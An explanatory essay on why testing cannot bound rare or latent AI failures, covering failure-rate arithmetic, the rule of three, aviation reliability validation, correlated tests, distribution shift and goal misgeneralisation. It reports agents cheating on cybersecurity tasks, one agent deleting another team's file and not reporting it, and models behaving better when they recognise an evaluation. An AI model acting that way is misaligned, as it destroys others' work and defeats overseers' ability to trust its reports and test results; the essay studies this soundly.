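# The limits of testing for rare and latent AI risks

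## What is a latent AI risk, and what would it mean to know its distribution?

A latent AI risk is the risk of a failure that an AI system is already disposed to produce but that no test has yet triggered. Any system that learns from data can have latent risks, from the obstacle detector in a driverless train to the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers test these systems before release, and the tests work well for common failures. A few dozen sums are enough to expose a model that gets one sum in ten wrong, but even a few thousand tests would almost certainly miss a model that gives dangerous medical advice to one patient in ten million.

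The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written for governments, defines a risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm" and a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm. Listing a hazard is easy, but assessing a risk requires numbers for both the probability and the severity of the harm, or at least a defensible range for each. Those numbers are hard to get for a failure that nobody has seen.

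### Dormant faults and latent failures

Engineers had terms for hidden defects long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as an event in which a system stops delivering correct service. The underlying cause is a fault, which is dormant until it produces an error, meaning a wrong state inside the system. Many errors never reach the user. A calendar program that mishandles 29 February, for example, contains a fault that stays dormant for years at a time. The paper also counts it as a failure when a system follows a specification that describes the intended function badly. This matters for AI because few people can write down in full what a good answer is.

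A programmer who finds a fault in ordinary software can trace it to a line of code and repair it. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, explains why this isn't possible for neural networks. Training adjusts many parameters whose individual meanings nobody knows, so there is no line to repair, and some inputs will always go wrong. One misclassified picture therefore does not show that the system is defective, and a customer may be quite content with a system that errs once in 10,000 cases. A latent failure in an AI model is thus like a dormant software fault, except that it can't be traced to a line of code, and the sensible questions are how often it will occur and how much damage it will do.

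### A rate needs a population

The failure rate is the probability that one use of a system, drawn from a stated distribution of uses, ends in a specified failure. It therefore depends on what counts as a use, how uses are distributed, and what counts as a failure. For a chatbot, one use may be a single prompt. For an agent, a model that works through a task with software tools, a whole task is a more natural unit. The choice of unit changes the rate. If each step goes badly wrong one time in a million and a task takes 500 steps, about one task in 2,000 goes badly wrong.

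The "stated distribution" matters just as much. Wiesbrock imagines an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 900 dogs and 100 cats and measures 86%. Both measurements are correct, but they describe different mixes of animals. Germany has roughly three dogs for every four cats, and on that mix the classifier gets 90.7% right. Its failure rate is therefore 6%, 14% or 9.3% depending on the mix, and a German customer should care about the 9.3%. Both testers could have reached that figure by weighting their results, since they had pictures of both animals and could look up the proportions. They could not have used weighting to account for foxes, because neither had any pictures of them.

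The test distribution is the population of inputs and situations from which the tests are drawn, and the deployment distribution is the population the system meets in real use. An input is out-of-distribution when, like the fox, it is unlike those on which the system was trained or tested. In the formal setup of *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an evaluator samples *m* queries from one distribution, users later send *n* queries from another, and the developer wants to know whether any of the *n* outputs will show the unwanted behaviour. The tests can miss it because the two distributions differ or, even when they are identical, because *n* is much larger than *m*.

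### Benchmarks, red-teaming and judges

Most published test results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test inputs with a fixed scoring rule. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, names the two ways people read benchmark scores. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions, and it is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a sample of them. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Anyone worried about latent failures needs the generalized figure for the deployment distribution, which may not resemble the benchmark at all.

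In red-teaming, people or programs search for inputs that make a system fail. This can find failures that no benchmark tests for. But a red team chooses inputs that seem likely to cause failures, so its success rate doesn't measure how often the system fails for ordinary users.

Both methods need a person, rule or model to judge whether an output counts as a failure, and this judge is part of the definition of the failure rate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use a trained model that gives each answer one of five scores between 0 and 1, and they count an answer as harmful if it scores 0.75 or more. A cut-off of 0.5 could give a higher rate for the same answers. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, advises evaluators to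 check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

Checking how often a judge agrees with people works well for common failures but offers little protection against rare ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one output in a million is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in a thousand. A million outputs then produce about 1,000 false alarms and one real failure. The judge agrees with people 99.9% of the time, yet its raw count overstates the failure rate about a thousandfold, so people have to review the flagged outputs.

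### Inputs, outputs and harm

Three things vary from one use to the next: the input, the output that the system samples for it, and the harm that follows.

A language model computes probabilities for the next word and usually draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and harmful instructions another. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. When the model always took the most probable next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each of the same requests, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer.

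The chance that one fixed input produces the failure is its elicitation probability, in the vocabulary of Jones and colleagues; *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) has "latent failure probability" for the same thing. The failure rate is the average of this quantity over the deployment distribution:

failure rate = sum over all inputs of (probability of the input) × (chance that the input produces the failure)

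Two models with the same average failure rate can pose different risks and need different tests. For example, two hypothetical models might each have a failure rate of one in a million. The first always fails on certain trigger inputs, which make up one in a million of all inputs, and never fails on the rest. The second has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on every input. Repeating a single question a thousand times reveals almost nothing about the first model, but it tests the second as well as a thousand different questions would. An attacker who finds a trigger in the first model can cause the failure at will, and a developer who finds it can block it, but the second model has no triggers to find.

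Real systems lie somewhere in between, and evaluators can measure where. NIST gives the example of two question sets from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, one of word problems about a table of penguins and one of exercises in spotting invalid arguments. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on both. On the penguin problems, more of the variation was between questions, and the models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question than they were on the argument exercises.

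Harm varies separately from both. A wrong drug dose may reach a pharmacist who spots the error or a parent who measures it out. The output is the same, and most judges would record one failure in each case. Avižienis and colleagues include both frequency and severity when they define a dependable system as one able to avoid failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". A benchmark that records only pass or fail measures only frequency. Including severity gives the expected harm of one use, which is the sum, over every combination of input and output, of the combination's probability times the average harm that follows from it.

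### The arithmetic of deployment scale

If a failure has a probability of one in a million per use and people use the system a million times a day, the expected number of failures is one a day. Angell and colleagues make this calculation in a footnote, but they conflate the expected number of failures with the chance of seeing at least one. If uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure on a given day is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and over a week it is about 99.9%. If failures cluster, for instance because a prompt that triggers one spreads on social media, the expected number is still one a day, but the daily chance of at least one is no longer 63%.

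A million uses a day is a small service by current standards. TechRound reports that ChatGPT received over 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, a figure OpenAI confirmed. A year later, OpenAI had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). At 2.5 billion prompts a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about 2,500 times a day. Typical test sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, according to Jones and colleagues.

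The way developers train models also gives us reason to expect failures at such low rates. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that many freshly trained models produce undesirable outputs frequently, and that developers then use further training and safeguards to make those outputs improbable. This pushes the outputs into the tail, the rare, extreme end of the distribution, but does not remove them.

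### Two invented systems

In a hypothetical example, System A fails once in 1,000 uses, and each failure costs $1,000. System B fails once in 10 million uses, and each failure costs $10 billion. A tester runs each system 1,000 times on inputs that perfectly match real use, with a judge who makes no mistakes.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Harm per failure | $1,000 | $10 billion |
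| Expected harm per use | $1 | $1,000 |
| Chance of passing all 1,000 tests | about 37% | about 99.99% |
| Expected failures per day at a million uses | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Expected harm per day at a million uses | $1 million | $1 billion |

The chance of passing is the chance of avoiding failure 1,000 times in a row, which is 0.999^1000 for A and 0.9999999^1000 for B. A buyer who prefers the system with fewer observed failures will pick B about 63% of the time and see a tie almost all the rest of the time. The buyer will pick A, which is a thousand times less harmful per use, about once in 27,000 attempts. A short trial with real users doesn't settle the matter either, because after a week at a million uses a day, there is still an even chance that B has not failed once.

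Real products usually have more than one way to fail. If a system has both kinds of failure, its expected harm is $1,001 per use, of which 1,000 tests will typically reveal about $1. If the developer then completely fixes the $1,000 failure, the next round of tests will almost certainly find no failures, even though the expected harm has fallen by only 0.1%, to $1,000 per use.

### Knowing the distribution

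Expected harm is still a single number, and it can be the same for a steady loss of $1,000 per use as for a rare loss of $10 billion, which would bankrupt most companies. Knowing the distribution of a risk means knowing, for every amount of harm, the probability that one use causes at least that much. For system A, the probability of losing $1,000 or more is one in 1,000, and the probability of losing $1 million or more is zero. For system B, both probabilities are one in 10 million. From the whole distribution, a developer could work out the expected harm, the chance of a catastrophe within a year, and the value of a safeguard that stops only the worst outcomes.

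Engineers can come close to knowing this distribution for some machines, because they have recorded failure times and defects for years. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) identifies the lack of such records as a major challenge for workplaces that adopt AI, and uses substitute distributions until better data exist. Data are scarcest for severe but rare behaviours, which "may only show up in very few edge cases" (*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, 2026).

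Four problems make it hard to infer the curve from test results. First, there are too few tests. Even thousands of tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate high enough to matter at deployment scale, though statisticians can calculate an upper bound on that rate. Second, test inputs are unrepresentative, because the deployment distribution contains situations that nobody included in the tests and changes after release. Third, a red team searching for bad inputs can try only a tiny fraction of what users and attackers might type. Fourth, some systems react to the test itself, so a model that recognises an evaluation may behave better there than in real use.

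## How much can a clean test result prove about a rare failure?

If a system fails with probability *p* on each use, it passes any one test with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, meaning the outcome of one doesn't change the odds for the next, it passes all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is the chance of a clean result, in which the tester observes no failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates this chance for AdvBench, a widely cited benchmark of 520 harmful requests. A model that gives a harmful answer to one such request in 100 has a 0.5% chance of a clean result. The chance rises to 59% for a model that does so once in 1,000 requests, and to 95% for one that does so once in 10,000.

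### The rule of three

A tester who has a clean result doesn't know *p* and has to reason backwards. The usual method is to find the failure rate at which a clean result would have been a one-in-20 fluke and to treat anything higher as ruled out. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 medical journal paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 520 tests without a failure, the exact bound is 0.57%, or one in 174.

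The "95% confidence" in this bound means that a tester who always uses this method will set the bound below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this model's failure rate is below 0.57%. That probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99%, by replacing 0.05 with 0.01 in the formula, raises the bound only from 0.57% to 0.88%. A single failure among the 520 tests would raise the 95% bound to about 0.9%. Ruling out lower failure rates is more expensive, because a bound one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many tests.

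| Failure rate | Chance that 520 tests are all clean | Clean tests needed to put the 95% bound at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.95% | about 3 million |

A clean run on 520 prompts rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.57%, and only if the prompts resemble real use. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion prompts a day, a 0.57% failure rate would mean about 14 million failures a day. To be 95% confident that the next *N* uses will contain fewer than one failure on average, a developer needs about 3*N* clean tests. For one day of ChatGPT use, that is 7.5 billion tests.

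### A million years of testing

Aviation engineers dealt with this arithmetic decades before AI developers did. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even this rate leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many safety-critical systems.

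In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA asked how long it would take to check such a requirement by running the software. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. A laboratory running one unit should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With ten units, which they consider about the most that budgets allow, the wait is 114,000 years, and even with 10,000 units it is 114 years.

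Those are average waiting times until one failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate. By the rule of three, a laboratory would have to run one unit for about 3.4 million years without a failure, about three times the average wait, to claim the required rate with 95% confidence.

Engineers had hoped to do better with reliability growth models. They would test a program until it failed, repair the fault, and repeat, recording how the failure rate dropped with each repair. A curve fitted to those rates would give an estimate of the latest version's failure rate without a fresh round of tests. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth, and on the fitted line each repair cut the rate by roughly three quarters.

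For a system that handles ten inputs a second, the requirement of one failure in a billion missions means fewer than 2.8 failures per million billion inputs. If the trend continued that far, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs. But engineers can repair only the faults they find, and the 23rd would cause a failure about once in 100 trillion inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years. The figures for the six programs range from 45,000 to 680,000 years, all far too long to test. Even these figures assume that a trend observed over six repairs holds for failure rates a hundred billion times lower.

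Software reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini explain why further testing brings diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so engineers remove them early. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing each one helps less. In test data from a military-style command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, from 6,380 to 74,364 units of running time, while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

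A repair can also introduce a new fault, with no limit on how bad it may be. Using tests alone, the only way to gain confidence in the repaired program is to run it for a long time without a failure, so the count of clean tests in effect starts again. Developers of language models face the same difficulty when they retrain a model to remove a bad behaviour, since retraining adjusts parameters that affect many other answers. Clean tests of the old model are evidence about the retrained model only to the extent that the two behave alike.

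### Starting from ignorance

The rule of three leaves open what a reasonable person should believe after a clean result. Littlewood and Strigini answer this with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it as results arrive. For an assessor who starts with a particular kind of "complete ignorance", the result is simple. If a program has run for a time *t₀* without failing, then

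chance of surviving a further time *t* = *t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*)

When *t* equals *t₀*, the probability is one half. After 1,000 clean hours, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. An assessor who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure must first observe a billion clean hours. Likewise, a chatbot that has answered a million test prompts without a dangerous error has an even chance of making one in its next million. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, it would answer that next million in about 35 seconds.

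Few assessors are completely ignorant, and one who starts with good reasons to expect a low failure rate can end with a stronger conclusion. But that conclusion then rests mostly on those reasons, not on the tests. In an example from the same paper, an assessor needs to show that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. The assessor can reach that conclusion only by more or less believing it before the tests began.

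Such a belief could come from the developer's record. If all of a company's previous *n* systems turned out to be safe enough, then under the same sort of initial ignorance, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will be too at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves a one-in-12 chance that the eleventh system is not safe enough. They consider even this optimistic, because it treats the new system as another member of the same series.

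### Faster tests and fallible judges

Running tests faster than real time greatly shortens testing for some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the million-year test takes 1.3 years. They set this case aside because a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second and can't be slowed down.

Chatbots are much easier to test than flight controllers, because a developer can send prompts to thousands of copies at once. A large company can run three million prompts, which is enough to bound the failure rate at one in a million if none of them produces a failure. Agents are harder to test. If each task takes an hour, three million tasks take about 340 years of running time, although 10,000 copies working in parallel would finish in under two weeks. Someone would then have to judge three million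 records of what the agents did.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) foresaw this shift in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observing that cheap computers had made very large simulated tests feasible since their first paper. The main doubts then concern other things, such as whether the test harness (the software that runs the tests) and the test oracle (which decides whether each output is correct, as the judge does in AI testing) are trustworthy. They also correct readers who had cited them for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had proposed no such number, because the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing.

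If a judge misses failures at random and catches a share *s* of them, it will flag a failure with probability *p* × *s* per test, so a clean result puts the bound at about 3/(*n* × *s*). With 520 tests and a judge that catches half of all failures, the bound doubles to about 1.1%. More tests can make up for random misses, but if the judge never detects a certain kind of failure, *s* is zero for that kind and no number of tests can bound its rate.

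A small chance that the test procedure is broken also limits what clean results can prove. Suppose an assessor gives even odds that a system has a failure rate of one in 1,000 or is perfectly safe, and allows a 1% chance that a bug makes the test harness report success whatever happens. After 10,000 clean tests, the assessor should still put the probability of a bad system at about 1%. A working harness would have caught the bad system with a probability of more than 99.99%, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possible bug. Another 10 million clean tests would barely change that estimate. Running the harness on a model known to fail would help much more.

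### When a clean result is strong evidence

Kaur compares two possible failure rates and asks how far a clean result should shift belief from one to the other. Take an elevated rate *p* and an acceptable rate half as high, since safety reports often claim to have cut failures by half. The likelihood ratio is the chance of the observed result under the elevated rate divided by its chance under the acceptable one:

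likelihood ratio of a clean result = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, and a smaller ratio favours the acceptable rate. If the elevated rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, a clean run on 520 prompts gives a ratio of 0.07. Someone who began at even odds should then give the elevated rate a probability of about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only from 50% to about 44%. At 0.01% and 0.005%, it falls to just over 49%.

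The rarer a failure is, the less surprising it is when tests don't find it. A tester needs about 1.4/*p* clean tests to halve the odds that the failure occurs at the elevated rate, *p*. That is 138 tests when *p* is 1%, 1,386 when it is 0.1%, and 138,629 when it is 0.001%. Cutting the odds tenfold takes about 3.3 times as many tests.

If the number of tests is capped, there is therefore a failure rate below which no benchmark can provide the required evidence, however varied its prompts. Kaur assumes that budgets allow at most 100,000 tests and asks only that the odds be halved, which puts this threshold at about one failure in 72,000. Three million independent tests would lower it to about one in two million, still well above the one-in-10-million failure rate in the earlier example of System B. The formula covers fixed prompts, but Kaur also extends it to red teams that adapt their attacks,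 for whom a few well-designed campaigns can provide more evidence than thousands of prompts.

Kaur's most surprising claim is that a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. With 520 prompts and the same pair of rates, this happens when the elevated rate is above 0.13%, about one in 750. At 1%, a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure on a logarithmic scale.

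In 520 tests, a model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times, and a model with a 0.5% rate should fail between two and three times. Seeing no failures favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14. Seeing one failure also favours it, by a factor of nearly 7, because one is still fewer than either model should produce. Kaur notes that a single failure favours the lower rate whenever the higher rate is above about 0.27%. A clean result is stronger evidence for the lower rate than a single failure is for the higher rate only when the higher rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

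The ranking also depends on what the tester wants to know. When the question is whether a model can produce a certain output at all, one reproducible example is far stronger evidence than any number of clean tests. If the chance of a false alarm is one in 100, the example multiplies by 100 the odds that the model can produce the output. A clean result barely changes those odds when the output is rare, as latent failures usually are.

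Kaur also examines eight published test suites, which range from 250 to 2,100 questions. Seven are big enough that a model with a 1% failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing without a failure, but none is big enough for that to hold at a 0.1% failure rate. The suites are weaker at comparing models. If one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, each suite has between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts for each model.

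The work is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory. Its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and readers can check the formulas themselves. The audit deserves more caution, because it uses only the number of prompts in each suite and assumes the failure rates. The suites also measure different things. The smallest, XSTest, checks whether models wrongly refuse 250 safe requests, and the largest, part of SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice exam. The audit shows which suites are too small for a given failure rate, but it can't show that a large enough suite has the right questions.

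### Tests that resemble one another

All these calculations assume that the tests are independent, but benchmark prompts seldom are. Authors often write one template, such as a request for instructions disguised as a film script, and fill in different details. If a model resists one version, it will probably resist the others, so 25 versions provide less information than 25 unrelated prompts.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

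design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of prompts in a family and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes within it. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In Kaur's example, each family has 25 prompts and the correlation is 0.1, so the design effect is 3.4. A benchmark of 520 prompts then provides about as much information as 153 independent prompts. For rare failures, a correlation of 0.1 is strong. If a model fails on one prompt in 1,000 overall, a failure on one prompt raises the chance of failure on another in the same family from 0.1% to about 10%.

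Putting 153 into the rule of three would raise the upper bound from 0.57% to about 1.9%. Kaur warns against treating this as exact, since the design effect describes the spread of an average and a clean result is an extreme outcome. A better method is the beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between families. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the bound is about 1.2%. The shortcut therefore overstates the bound in this case, but the usual calculation, which ignores families, understates it by a factor of two.

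Repeated sampling raises the same problem. In 2023, Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. It sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts rather than responses. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce such a response. The share of harmful responses, which is closer to what users experience, can't be calculated from the published figures. One of the four prompts produced harmful responses about half the time, so the five samples for a prompt were clearly related.

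Calculating the design effect requires a value for the correlation, which can't be estimated from a clean result because there are no failures. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which lets the assessor remain unsure about the correlation. The assessor states only a few beliefs, such as "I am 95% sure that the tests are not positively correlated". Many priors fit those beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system. The result is therefore a lower bound on the confidence the assessor can have in the system, given those beliefs.

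Salako and Zhao describe dependence with two numbers, the overall chance of failure *x* and the chance *λ* that a test fails if the one before it failed. If *λ* equals *x*, the tests are independent and the chance of a clean result is (1 − *x*)ⁿ, as before. If *λ* is 1, every test repeats the first outcome, so the chance of a clean result is 1 − *x* however many tests there are. A system with a failure rate just above one in 10,000 would then have a probability of almost 0.9999 of passing a billion tests.

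Salako and Zhao consider a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, which British assessors used for part of the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. If the tests are independent, the classical method needs about 46,000 clean results for 99% confidence. Salako and Zhao then suppose that assessors give a 5% probability to positive correlation between tests and 5% to negative correlation. At first, the conservative confidence grows almost as fast as it would with independent tests. Its growth then slows, and the confidence peaks and falls, eventually approaching zero as clean results accumulate.

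Confidence falls because even a good system with a tiny failure rate should eventually fail in an extremely long series of independent tests, whereas a bad system whose outcomes are perfectly correlated may never fail. The longer the clean series, the more likely the second explanation becomes relative to the first. In practice, perfect correlation could mean that every test was too easy or that the judge couldn't recognise the failure. Allowing for negative correlation made no visible difference. If positive correlation is ruled out, confidence rises towards certainty as clean results accumulate.

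This worst case uses the most pessimistic prior that the assessor's stated beliefs allow, and it assumes that no system is perfect. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which the conservative and ordinary calculations agree much better if the assessor gives some probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. Doing so will rarely be reasonable for a language model that samples its words at random. It is more useful to look for evidence against the correlation, for instance by adding unrelated prompts and checking that the judge catches planted failures.

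### Measuring frequent failures

Tests measure frequent failures much better than rare ones, and some worrying behaviour of current AI agents is frequent enough to detect in a few hundred runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined how often models cheat in cybersecurity tests, for example by searching the internet for the answer or attacking a system outside the task. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%). If the runs were independent, the 95% interval is roughly 11% to 18%. The other four models ranged from 7.8% to 12.6%. An automated monitor labelled the runs, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the results as lower-bound estimates because the monitor may have missed some cases.

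The differences between models can be even larger. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security startup Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models covered, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, at 62.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

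Ten independent runs would usually be enough to distinguish a model that cheats 62.8% of the time from one that cheats 0.8% of the time. The first has about a one-in-20,000 chance of getting through all ten without cheating, while the second has a 92% chance. Smaller differences are harder to establish with 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. That interval is far below the score for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only just excludes the 8.0% that Gray Swan measured for Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon.

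## Why can a system pass its tests and fail in situations they did not contain?

Gray Swan's score of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra is an average over 25 scenarios. More runs of the same scenarios would make the figure more precise but would reveal little about how the agent behaves in other scenarios. Likewise, the rule of three bounds the failure rate only under the test distribution. To apply the bound to real use, a developer has to assume something about how the test distribution relates to the distribution of situations in real use.

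### No bound without a link

Suppose a chatbot fails in every conversation of more than 50 messages and only in those. One in a million test conversations is that long, but half of real conversations are. A tester who runs 520 tests has a 99.95% chance of seeing no failures, which would give an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. That bound is correct for the test distribution, where the failure rate is one in a million, but the failure rate in real use is 50%.

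The example works with any numbers. In Kaur's general version, a system fails only in some region of possible inputs. That region can be arbitrarily rare in the tests and arbitrarily common in use, so the deployment failure rate can be close to 100% even when the tests find no failures. A clean result therefore puts no upper bound on the deployment failure rate unless the tester adds a linking assumption, a claim about how deployment resembles the tests.

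One simple linking assumption is that no input is more than *k* times as common in use as in the tests. Each failing input then adds at most *k* times as much to the deployment failure rate as to the test failure rate, so

deployment failure rate ≤ *k* × test failure rate

If *k* is 10, the bound of 0.57% becomes 5.7%. In the chatbot example *k* is 500,000, so the bound is far above 100% and therefore useless. No value of *k* is large enough for an input that occurs in use but never in the tests.

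The same obstacle arises in domain adaptation, the study of how a program trained on one population performs on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) considers a region with no training examples in a proposition called "support mismatch impossibility". Two problems can agree on everything the learner has seen but have different correct answers in that region, so no learner can guarantee a low error on both. Even assumptions that sound strong may not be enough to prevent failure. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a case in which each input has the same correct answer in both populations and some single rule does well on both. A learner that sees correct answers from only one population can still, more often than not, get over half of the other population wrong.

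### Different systems with the same test results

Many different systems can behave identically on every test and differently in situations the tests did not contain. The test results alone cannot show which of these systems the developer has built. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one theory.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that models trained with ordinary methods can pass a test and still fail in situations it did not contain. They trained 50 image classifiers on the same pictures with the same procedure, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the network's starting values. On the standard test the models performed almost identically, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points.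 On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model two standard deviations above that average would get about 24.5% right, and one equally far below it about 15%.

The 50 models differed in how well they handled pixelated pictures, which shows that training had left this ability largely to chance. If the only problem had been that the training pictures were sharper than the test pictures, performance should have dropped by about the same amount in all of them. Standard test scores were also little help in predicting which models would handle pixelated pictures best.

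The same team trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They compared how well two versions' estimated probabilities of disease matched the actual frequencies. The two versions performed almost identically on this measure for pictures from the four types of camera in the training data, but differed markedly for a fifth type. A clinic that bought the fifth type could not have seen this difference in the standard results.

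### The coin at the end of the level

Underdetermination can also affect the goal that a system appears to pursue. In the best-known demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. In CoinRun, a character runs from left to right past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level.

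The agent became good at the game. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, it still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had learned to go right. More tests on levels like the training levels would not have revealed the difference.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 50,000 test levels. Their agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of them, but a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got the coin in 55.50% by running into it. The trained agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding monsters and pits. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

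In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Both choices were consistent with its training, in which the target was always both yellow and a line.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. This can do more damage than a simple breakdown. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. The agent got stuck and did little when the researchers turned its view upside down. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner skilfully and kept losing points.

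Shah and colleagues also found a harmless case in a language model. They gave Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked algebra problems, each with exactly two unknowns whose values the model had to ask for. Gopher then handled problems with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?"

### Misalignment that needs a cue

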